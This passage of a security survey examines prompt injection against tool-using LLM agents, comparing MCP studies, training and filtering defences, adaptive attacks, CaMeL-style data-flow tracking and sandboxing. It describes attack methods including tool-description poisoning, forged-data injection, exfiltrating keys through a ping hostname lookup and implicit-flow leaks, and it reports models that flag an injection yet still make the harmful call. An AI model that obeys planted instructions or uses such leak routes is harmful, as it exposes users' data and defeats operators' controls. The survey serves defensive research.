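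| | Gasmi and colleagues | Maloyan and Namiot |
|---|---|---|
| What MCP is compared with | Function calling on Azure and AWS | Direct calls to equivalent functions |
| Where the attacker starts | Anywhere from the user's request to the agent's internal messages | In control of one server, or of content that a server retrieves |
| Types of attack | Prompt injection and attacks on the software | Almost entirely prompt injection |
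| MCP's effect on attacks on the model | 9 points higher | 26 points higher |
| MCP's effect on attacks on the software | 31 points lower | Not measured separately |

The different starting points explain most of the remaining conflict. In Gasmi and colleagues' study, the attacker often has to get past a separate server, whereas in Maloyan and Namiot's, the attacker controls a server from the beginning and can use its connection to the agent.

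Both situations are realistic. If the shop writes its own MCP server and protects it well, keeping it separate from the agent may limit the damage from a break-in. If it installs a stranger's server, the stranger may be the attacker. A single ranking of function calling and MCP hides this difference, so the shop can learn more by asking who runs each tool.

The two papers' agreement about attacks on the model is only moderate evidence, because their estimates differ almost threefold and both papers' numbers have problems. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

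### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either comparison with 2026 models. Even some recent MCP studies use older models, such as *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), which tests only the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families.

Shaikh and Montaruli's tool-poisoning experiment is the closest thing to a replication. In July 2026 they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using 11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. The experiment shows how much the software between MCP and the model matters, but it can't show what MCP adds, because every setup connected to the same kind of MCP servers.

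The choice of version usually mattered little. The average attack success rate was 22.9%, and nine of the 12 versions scored between 23.4% and 26.1%, including the plain interface at 25.3%. Of the other three, Pydantic AI scored lower (16.6%) because it rejected any tool with the same name as an existing one, and AG2 (4.6%) because it rarely completed the outgoing call that the attacker wanted. Smolagents scored higher (34.4%), apparently because it presented tools to the model as program code. Even among the nine similar versions, though, the success rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points.

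The choice of model mattered far more. The success rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The averages in the two earlier studies, which covered three and seven models, therefore depend heavily on which models the researchers picked.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that results for MCP also vary by client. In its tests of four tool-poisoning attacks on seven clients, success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. If a study compared function calling with only one of these clients, its conclusion about MCP could depend heavily on which client it used.

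In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in an otherwise identical agent. They separated attacks visible to the model from attacks that happened elsewhere, a distinction that would have helped Gasmi and colleagues. One attack, which redirected the client's network connection to a different server, succeeded with all nine models because none of them could detect it. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.7, at 44.3% overall, but attacks on the connection still worked against it 73.3% of the time.

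That 44.3% is far higher than the 1.5% Shaikh and Montaruli found for the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.8. The two studies used different attacks and different definitions of success, so most of the difference is not a sign of progress. This is another reason to compare function calling and MCP only within the same experiment.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) gives better evidence of whether the older results hold for newer models, because it reports the same attacks on two generations of models. The attacks target WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents. Two attacks that relied mainly on a malicious tool being present worked every time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one still worked in 94% of cases and the other in 100%. Attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description mostly became less effective. One's average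 success rate fell from 74% to 59%, and another's from 35% to 17%.

If this pattern holds more widely, better models would reduce the prompt injection figures in both earlier studies but do little to stop an attacker who can alter messages or redirect connections. Even a model that detects an attack may not stop it. Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks succeeded only ten times against Claude Sonnet 5, but in four of those the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call.

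## Can a model be made to tell instructions from data?

With a parameterised query, a program sends the customer's text separately from the command, and the database treats that text only as a value. A model with an equivalent protection could read a ticket containing planted instructions without ever obeying them. Researchers have largely solved the problem of sending outside text to a model separately from its instructions. To stop the model from obeying that text, they depend on training or on wording in the prompt, which make obedience less likely but don't rule it out.

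### Marking outside text

The cheapest approach leaves the model as it is and changes how the text looks. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to do this, each combined with a warning in the prompt:

- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so the mark runs all the way through.
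- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

Microsoft researchers tested these defences on 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed the instruction in 50% to 60% of its summaries. A warning alone made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero.

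Datamarking didn't lower the model's scores on four standard language tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed much worse with encoded text because it made mistakes when decoding, but GPT-4 performed well. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can type them too.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests another explanation for the good results. Its system inserts a marker every eight characters, often in the middle of a word. The paper reports that this works mainly by breaking the attacker's key phrases into unusual tokens, and that it would probably work poorly in some languages. If so, the markers make the model worse at recognising the attacker's words as an instruction, without teaching it to consider who wrote the text.

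### A separate channel for data

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) set out in *StruQ* to build a direct equivalent of the parameterised query. They compare prompt injection to a trick on early telephone networks, which used a 2600 Hz tone to signal that a caller had hung up. The tone travelled on the same line as the caller's voice, so people could make free calls by playing it into the handset. Telephone companies fixed this by separating the signals from the voices.

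The first of StruQ's two parts is an ordinary program that takes the developer's prompt and the outside data as separate inputs. It joins them with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, repeating until none are left, so an attacker can't insert a real separator. This guarantee is as firm as a parameterised query's because ordinary code enforces it.

But the model still receives a single sequence, so it has to learn what the separator means. The researchers trained it on ordinary examples mixed with examples that had an extra instruction in the data. In the second kind, the correct answer ignored the extra instruction. They then tested whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed word:

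| Attack | Llama 7B, before | Llama 7B, after | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest handwritten attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Text refined by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text calculated from the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The quality of the models' ordinary answers hardly changed. The last row is for an attacker with full access to the model, which outsiders don't have with a commercial product. Still, it shows that an attacker doesn't need to forge the separator if he can find text that makes the model ignore it.

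### Training against the wrong answer

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that it isn't enough to show the model only the right answer, as StruQ's training does. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᴸ possible answers of length L, so making one good answer more likely may do little to make a particular bad one less likely.

SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers to the same input x. If x is a request to summarise a ticket that contains a planted question, the good answer g is the summary and the bad answer b is a reply to the question. Training minimises

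loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(g|x) / π₀(g|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x))]).

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely and the bad one less likely, while the comparison with π₀ discourages other large changes to the model. A program creates each attack by pasting an instruction from one training example into another, and the first example already contains the answer to that instruction, so nobody has to write the attacks or label the answers.

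The strongest attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time on two models. StruQ cut these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign cut them to 1% and 8%. No handwritten attack worked against SecAlign.

But these tests used short texts and simple tasks. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that SecAlign seriously impaired agents. SecAlign's training always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw, which in an agent is often the user's own request. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

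Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning instead. It also uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples, so that the model doesn't learn another model's style. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B on three agent benchmarks. The middle column gives results for a version trained on the model's own answers, but with all the planted instructions still at the end.

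| | Original model | Instructions always at the end | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: normal tasks completed | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent: attacks that succeeded | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| WASP: normal tasks completed | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| WASP: attacks that succeeded | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The middle version had a perfect security score on all three benchmarks but would have been nearly useless at AgentDojo's tasks. Meta-SecAlign is only slightly less secure and can still do its job, which makes it the most convincing of these training methods on standard tests.

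### Ranking the sources of instructions

StruQ and its successors mainly distinguish a trusted prompt from untrusted data. The shop's agent needs at least three levels of trust, because a customer's messages should count for more than a web page but less than the shop's rules. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's system message above the user's message, and both above tool results.

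The researchers trained the model to follow all of its instructions when they are compatible. They split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to write the same poem. When a lower-level instruction conflicts with a higher-level one, the model should answer as if it had never seen the lower-level one, or refuse if it can't proceed.

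This training improved the model's defence against attempts to extract its system message by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although it was not trained on any. The model also refused some harmless requests. Chen and colleagues separately tested GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model reportedly trained in this way, and found that a simple planted instruction worked 1% of the time.

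For simplicity, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore. That works for a page of sports results but not for the shop's tickets, where the agent may have to act on a customer's request while ignoring a planted request for someone else's address. This problem doesn't arise with a database, which never acts on instructions in a value.

Trained priority also depends on the program labelling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model is trained to give more influence to text with a privileged label. If the shop's code pastes a ticket into the user's message, the training helps the attacker.

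Damianakis and Psounis, summarising several vendors' documents, put tool descriptions from MCP servers in the lowest tier, along with web pages. But OpenAI's system inserts function descriptions into the system message, so a program that passes on a stranger's description in the usual way may give it a high priority.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and accounts for how serious each violation is. The paper compares its ranking with "no write up", an old computer security rule that stops a less trusted program from changing more trusted data. The comparison describes the goal well, but a trained model only tends to follow the rule, whereas an operating system enforces it by refusing the change.

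### Filters and deny-lists

Developers can also have a separate model check text for planted instructions before the main model reads it. The nearest equivalent in web security is a deny-list, which blocks input that matches known attack patterns. Both are popular because developers can add them without rebuilding the application.

Deny-lists and trained filters fail for similar reasons. A deny-list misses attacks its author didn't anticipate, as LangChain's developers found with PALChain. A trained filter can recognise some rewording that a fixed list would miss, but nobody can read its rules to find the gaps. Its task is also harder. An SQL filter looks for fragments of a formal language in a field that rarely needs them, whereas tickets are full of ordinary requests, and a malicious one may look like the rest.

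More importantly, if an attack gets past the deny-list on a well-built website, a parameterised query still treats it as data, whereas an agent passes it to a model that may or may not follow it.

False alarms can make a filter impractical even when it catches most attacks. Suppose a filter checks every function call and wrongly stops 12% of the correct ones. If the agent makes five calls for each ticket and the errors are independent, it will interrupt

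1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%

of tickets that contain no attack. The 12% is realistic for at least one filter in a recent experiment on small models.

### Tests on small function-calling models

Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis (2026), in *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents*, tested eight defences on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had to pick the right function for 172 requests, while the attacker tried to make it call a harmful one. The attack text was in the user's request, in the tools' descriptions, or split between the descriptions and the tools' code. Without defences, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

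| Model | In the request | In the descriptions | In the descriptions and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 94% | 95% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58% | 23% | 2% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 56% | 12% | 1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Granite 3.3 shows how misleading a single test can be. It resisted every attack in the user's request, which the previous version did not, but was much more vulnerable to poisoned descriptions.

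Four of the defences used a filter model. One caught every attack in the user's request without a false alarm, but was ineffective against poisoned tools. Another caught every poisoned tool but also flagged a very large share of harmless ones. A third checked whether the chosen function suited the request, and flagged 11% to 13% of calls when there was no attack. The fourth checked whether the available tools suited the request, and raised the most false alarms.

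Two other defences did better. In one, a second model rewrote each tool's description using only the tool's code, which reduced the success rate of both tool-poisoning attacks to zero. A company can do this with its own tools or with open-source ones, but the operator of a remote MCP server doesn't have to reveal the server's code.

The other added a "watermark", calculated with a secret key, to the name of each approved tool. The program checked the watermark before running a tool, so it caught every call to the harmful function. This is ordinary authentication and doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. It worked because the attacker always wanted a function that the owner hadn't approved. It wouldn't stop a planted ticket from getting the model to misuse the shop's own `send_email`. Llama 3.2 also had trouble copying the watermarks exactly, so the program rejected many of its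 correct choices.

Dolcetti and colleagues conclude that the defences aren't ready for real use. The result probably doesn't apply directly to the largest models, which are better at following complicated instructions, but many companies run small models because they are cheap.

### Tool descriptions that warn the model

Tool poisoning works because a tool's description influences what the model does. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses that influence for defence. Its system, SPELLSMITH, is meant for honest servers with flawed code.

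Of 53 recorded flaws examined in MCP servers, 43 were taint-style. Repairs took 37 days on average and changed about 200 lines of code. Four of the 41 repaired flaws were still exploitable. Only 7% of the 1,856 tool descriptions collected contained any security guidance.

SPELLSMITH works in three steps:

1. It uses a tool's name, description and arguments to estimate what could go wrong. For example, a tool that accepts a web address might fetch pages from an internal network.
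2. It adds a warning to the description that names the dangerous argument and the requests the model should reject.
3. Before a call runs, it has the model reconsider whether the call fits the user's request and whether the arguments are safe.

The researchers tested this on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with 792 malicious prompts. They also tried a general warning and a warning about the wrong type of flaw.

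| Description | Attack success | Attack success with the check before the call |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SPELLSMITH's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With every step in place, any attack succeeded for only one of the 792 prompts. The check before the call accounted for most of the reduction, since it cut the rate to about 2% even with the original descriptions.

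Surprisingly, a warning about the wrong flaw worked almost as well as a warning about the right one. Perhaps any specific warning makes the model more suspicious in general. If so, the model may also refuse legitimate calls, such as an employee's request to convert a page on the company's own network. Shi and colleagues didn't measure this, so it's unclear how much usefulness the model loses in reaching the low rate.

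The SPELLSMITH paper presents its method as an alternative to repairing the code. The method makes more sense as a temporary measure while developers make the repair, because the flaw is still in the server and anyone who can call the tool without going through the protected model can still exploit it.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Most of the results so far come from attacks that the researchers chose in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

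| Defence | Standard attacks | Attackers who adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | 2% or less for handwritten attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Filters did no better. The researchers tested four, and attackers got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Many of the texts used in successful attacks looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of ordinary text. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated.

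Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their attackers had a lot of computing power, and some had more feedback than a stranger who files a ticket would get. The figures therefore don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. But they show that a near-zero success rate for standard attacks is little evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker, and that SecAlign's apparent success against unfamiliar attacks was a poor guide to how it would fare against later ones.

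The strongest commercial models now do better than these defended research models, though nobody has measured them under the same conditions. In Gray Swan's public competition, only 0.5% of attempts against the most resistant model succeeded, but participants succeeded against every model at least once. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI now publicly treats prompt injection as a problem developers can contain but not solve, as the NCSC already did.

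### When is a low rate good enough?

A parameterised query's guarantee covers every possible input, whereas a test of a trained model gives only an average success rate over the attacks that the tester tried. That average can be tiny even if some untested text works nearly every time. An attacker who finds such text can reuse it, perhaps against every company that uses the same model. Even an unreliable attack is likely to succeed eventually if the attacker keeps trying. And if the developer retrains the model, the old test results may no longer apply.

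A low rate still helps, because many attackers don't adapt. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found just over 12,000 prompt injections, or about one for every 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's finding that malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An agent that reads ordinary web pages will therefore meet few attacks, and a well-trained model should resist most of those copied from elsewhere. The shop's agent is a more attractive target because it can reach customers' data, so someone may write an attack for it.

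The shop can make a rough estimate of its risk:

expected yearly damage = attempts per year × success rate × damage per success.

With 200 attempts a year and a success rate of 0.5%, the shop should expect about one successful attack a year. If the agent only summarises tickets for staff, that might mean one misleading summary, which a staff member could notice by reading the ticket. The shop could reasonably accept that risk. If the agent can read every customer's record and email anyone, a single success could expose the whole database. A model that resists 99.5% of attempts isn't safe enough for that job without limits that still hold when the model is fooled.

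## Do least privilege, isolation and data-flow tracking carry over?

The shop has to put its limits in ordinary code if it wants them to hold even when a planted ticket misleads the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, recommends designing an agent to assume its model can't be trusted. Operating systems already treat programs this way. Any program can request to open a file, but the operating system allows or denies the request.

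### A check on every call

Two of the principles behind this design come from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Least privilege means that each part of a system has only the permissions it needs for its job. Complete mediation means that the system checks every request against its rules.

The reference monitor checks each request against an explicit set of rules, called a security policy, and allows or rejects the request. Designers keep the monitor and the policy small and separate from everything an attacker might influence, including the model.

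An agent has an obvious place for a reference monitor, because ordinary code already runs every function call. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that intercepts each call just before the tool runs and forwards it only if the agent has the right capability. The shop could check the recipient of every email in the same place. David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine his attack, so the monitor may reveal him through failed calls before he succeeds.

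Another advantage of a written policy over training is that removing a permission can't make a previously blocked action possible, as long as the monitor works. Retraining a model can fix one weakness and worsen another, as happened with Granite 3.3.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested separation of duties in agents that run commands and change files. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate approves or rejects it, an executor runs it and an auditor keeps a record. Proposals arrive in a structured format, so the gate doesn't have to interpret shell commands, which is much like the task PALChain's filters failed at. Each approval works once and covers only the exact bytes that will run, so nobody can change the action after the check. The attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the gate rejected 11.1% of legitimate actions.

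*Bounded Agents* (2026) goes further in testing the monitor on its own. After the agent's first legitimate call, the test inserts the attacker's call directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. This tests the design rule well because the model's own resistance to attack can't make a weak policy look effective.

Even a monitor that checks every call can approve the wrong one. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it allowed `ping` without asking. `ping` checks whether another computer is reachable, and it looks up the computer's name first. An instruction hidden in a code file could lead the agent to read secret keys and put them in that name, and the lookup would then send them to the attacker's server. Programmers have made similar mistakes in lists of permitted commands for decades.

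### Permissions for a task written at run time

Least privilege is easier to apply to a conventional program because its developer knows what the program does. An Android developer chooses from a fixed set of permissions, and anyone with the app's code can check whether the app needs the ones chosen. The developer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know in advance what it will do, because the user describes a new task each time and the model decides on the steps.

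In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request.

Suppose the user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs different permissions, but its input already contains text that strangers wrote on the page. Starting a new conversation would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Christodorescu and colleagues consider changing the policy safely mid-conversation an unsolved problem.

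A second model could write the policy for each task, but it might misunderstand the task or fall for planted text itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for such translations. If N is the user's request in plain language and P is the formal policy, then for every action a in every situation s that the agent can reach,

P allows a in s if and only if N permits a in s.

No program can check this with certainty, because N is often ambiguous. If a user asks the agent not to share anything sensitive, someone still has to define "sensitive".

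Least privilege is easier to apply to the shop's agent. The agent has four functions and handles a few kinds of request, so a programmer could write a policy for each kind in advance. Least privilege therefore carries over best to agents that, like most conventional programs, do a narrow job.

### Dropping privileges after reading a stranger's text

The shop could also set permissions according to what the model has read. Under the rule that David C recommends, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. If a conversation contains text from several people, the safe version of the rule is

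permissions = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ,

where Aᵢ is the set of actions that the i-th author may take, and the symbol ∩ means that only actions permitted to all of them remain. This is an old idea. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba described a policy under which a program that reads less trusted data becomes less trusted itself.

The rule is very restrictive. Under the formula, once the agent has read tickets from two customers, it can't read any orders, because the two customers have none in common. The restriction has to last as long as the ticket text stays in the model's input, and it has to apply to any notes the agent saves.

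The shop can avoid much of this loss by starting a separate conversation for each ticket. The agent can then handle each of fifty tickets with its own set of permissions. But if the staff member wants one summary of all fifty, something has to combine the results without putting the attacker's text back into a conversation that has the staff member's privileges.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to design an agent to deal with this problem. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger harmful actions. The table applies the patterns to the shop.

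| Pattern | How the shop could use it | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Make the model pick a different action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its function calls before reading a ticket | Change an argument, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each ticket and can answer only yes or no | Get his own ticket misclassified |
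| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads tickets but has no tools | Change a value that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any ticket is read | Change a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer | Influence which information the model looks up |

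Map-reduce would let the staff member count refund requests across fifty tickets. Each yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a malicious ticket can affect only its own answer. Map-reduce wouldn't give her a free-text summary, though, because a summary could contain the attacker's instructions.

A fixed plan can also be less restrictive than it seems. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan permits only searching for and moving files. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

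One of their ten case studies is a furniture retailer's chatbot, much like the shop's agent. They suggest that the program keep a list of approved requests and run whichever one most resembles the customer's message. This is safe if every request on the list is safe, but the chatbot will reject reasonable questions that the developers didn't expect. To stop customers from manipulating the wording of an answer, the program can also remove the customer's message before the model writes the answer.

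The case studies are design exercises, so they don't show how often customers would find such a chatbot frustrating. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and advise developers to build agents for particular applications. Kim and colleagues also describe a general trade-off between flexibility and security.

### CaMeL and the support agent

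CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines two models with data-flow tracking. A planning model turns the user's request into a program. A reading model processes untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter written in ordinary code runs the program and records where each value came from.

Suppose a staff member asks the agent to answer ticket 731 with the status of the customer's order. Before anything opens the ticket, the planning model might write:

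```
ticket = read_ticket(731)
number = ask_reader("Find the order number", ticket.text)
order  = query_orders(number)
send_email(ticket.customer_email, order.status)
```

The interpreter then runs the program line by line and keeps a record like this:

| Value | Source | What the ticket's author controls |
|---|---|---|
| 731 | The staff member's request | Nothing |
| `ticket.customer_email` | The shop's account records | Only his own account's address |
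| `number` | The ticket's text, through the reading model | The whole value |
| `order` | The shop's database, using `number` | Which order the program looks up |

If the ticket contains an instruction to email the whole customer list, the reading model may follow it but can only return a strange value for `number`. The planning model never receives the ticket, so the attacker can't add a fifth line to the program.

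He can still write another customer's order number in the ticket. The program would then fetch that customer's order and email its status to him, using exactly the calls that the model planned. To prevent this, the shop needs a policy that data from an order may go only to the customer who placed it. Before running `send_email`, the interpreter compares the recipient with the order's owner and blocks the call if they differ.

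A permission check on `query_orders` would also stop this attack, but it might stop the staff member from seeing the order. Data-flow tracking can let her see it while preventing the agent from emailing it to a stranger. The main difference is that information-flow control, the general name for data-flow tracking with rules, restricts where data may go after it is read, while access control restricts who may read it.

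In a simple version, each value has a set of labels, such as U for untrusted and S for secret. When a program computes a new value from two others, the new value gets both sets:

labels(result) = labels(first input) ∪ labels(second input).

A reply that combines a ticket labelled {U} with an order labelled {S} therefore carries both labels, {U, S}, and the interpreter can reject it at any sink that doesn't accept both.

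Data-flow tracking works well in ordinary code, where a program can follow each variable. Inside a language model, any part of the input may influence any part of the output, so the output must carry every label from the input. If the shop gives the reading model twenty documents, even a one-word answer gets the labels of all twenty. After a few such steps, nearly everything has every label, and the policy must either block most calls or make exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion" and lists it as an open research problem.

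### How much useful work is left?

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of the normal tasks with each of the two models they tested, about half as many as with the checks off.

Much of CaMeL's protection comes from the plan alone. The researchers paired each banking task with nine attacks, and in 97 of the 144 pairs, the plan for the user's task would never include what the attacker wanted. The other 47 pairs are a better test of data-flow tracking. With the checks off, CaMeL still resisted 138 of 141 attempts from these pairs on one model. On that evidence, the shop would lose half of the agent's usefulness to stop the last few attacks.

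The loss also occurs in TypeGuard, a separate system with similar policies. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 team-chat tasks without its policies and only eight with them. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers concluded that many of the tasks need data to move in ways that no secure policy would permit.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, on several models. In nine combinations of defence and model, attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. The share of normal tasks completed ranged from 26% to 67% and depended heavily on how well the model could plan. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63% of tasks, but standard attacks succeeded against it half the time.

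Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can call `query_orders`, look at the result and work out which field holds the status. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that tool descriptions had to specify the exact format of each result before the system became reasonably useful. The shop could add these formats to its tool descriptions, but it would have to keep them up to date.

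CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes this to the planning model's long programs, the extra calls to the reading model and the need to regenerate a program after an error.

### Old mistakes in data-flow tracking

Researchers have studied information-flow control since the 1970s, and some of the early mistakes have reappeared in agents. Garby and colleagues show how a program could get around CaMeL's tracking. In this version of their example, the account balance is secret and everything else starts as public:

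```
rich  = True
small = True
if balance > 10000: small = False
if small: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, `small` becomes false and CaMeL labels it secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. The email goes out and reveals that the balance is above 10,000. CaMeL labels a variable when a line changes it, but here the information leaks because a line doesn't run. J. S. Fenton described this problem in 1974.

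There is another gap outside the interpreter. When CaMeL blocks a program, ordinary code that doesn't track secrets can try again. Whether a policy blocks an attempt may depend on a secret, so enough attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

Someone who only plants a ticket would have trouble using either gap, because he doesn't write the program. The gaps matter more if the user is malicious or if an attacker has tampered with the planning model.

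Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language to close such gaps and verified its main guarantee with a proof checker. Roughly, if a plan makes no exceptions, untrusted input can't influence any value the system labels as trusted, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

The agent Randori can make explicit exceptions, called endorsements, to treat particular untrusted values as trusted. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. But the proof doesn't show that an endorsement is wise, and a careless planning model could make too many.

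### Tasks that require trusting the text

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. A user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker has replaced the file with his own payment request. Without endorsements, Randori blocked this attack but also couldn't make a legitimate payment from a file.

CaMeL failed on this task too, and Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers consider the attack outside its scope. The tracking works correctly, since the interpreter records that the payment details came from the file, but it can't determine whether those details are genuine. Ordinary software has the same problem with a forged invoice, and companies deal with it by confirming new payment details through another channel or limiting payments to approved suppliers.

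An open-ended request can undo the protection of a fixed plan. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file mentioned. With the policy checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could then choose the agent's actions.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe a way to mislead an agent without giving it new instructions. In the shop, a customer could write a ticket that seems to end halfway through and continues with what looks like a separate message from the manager approving a refund. The model may mistake the second part for a real message and still do what the staff member asked, but based on forged data.

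This resembles SQL injection because the attacker imitates the characters that separate pieces of data. A database recognises only the exact characters, but a model may accept similar ones. When Choi and colleagues used dollar signs where the real format had quotation marks, GPT-5.2 still accepted the forged data 38.8% of the time. Escaping quotation marks so that they are treated as ordinary text, a standard defence for web applications, therefore doesn't work reliably here.

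They compared two remedies on GPT-5.2:

| | Forged data accepted | Correct answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.8% | 84.8% |
| Remove punctuation used as separators | 3.0% | 67.9% |
| Add a random code to each field's name | 3.0% | 83.9% |

The random code works because an outsider can't guess the name of a real field, but it protects only data that has named fields.

Several agent defences cut the success rate of attacks with planted instructions to between 0% and 0.7%, while attacks with forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. A fixed plan doesn't help, because forged data can change the arguments of the function calls without changing the plan. A separate reading model can also misread the data. Data-flow tracking can stop the attack if its rules are detailed enough. In the shop, for example, the interpreter could take the author's name from the ticket system's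 own record instead of using a model to identify it.

### Isolation and sandboxes

Developers can also limit damage by isolating parts of an agent from one another. *IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a system that runs each app an agent uses separately, much as a modern browser separates websites. This could prevent one app's hostile description from influencing how the agent uses another.

IsolateGPT's isolation added about 30% to the response time for roughly three-quarters of the test requests, and the delay grew with the number of apps involved. An early browser prototype with similar isolation took about 44% longer to load a page. Browser makers later reduced such delays, so a 30% slowdown isn't a serious objection to isolation. However, the IsolateGPT tests granted every permission request automatically, so the 30% figure leaves out the time a real user would spend reading and answering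 the requests.

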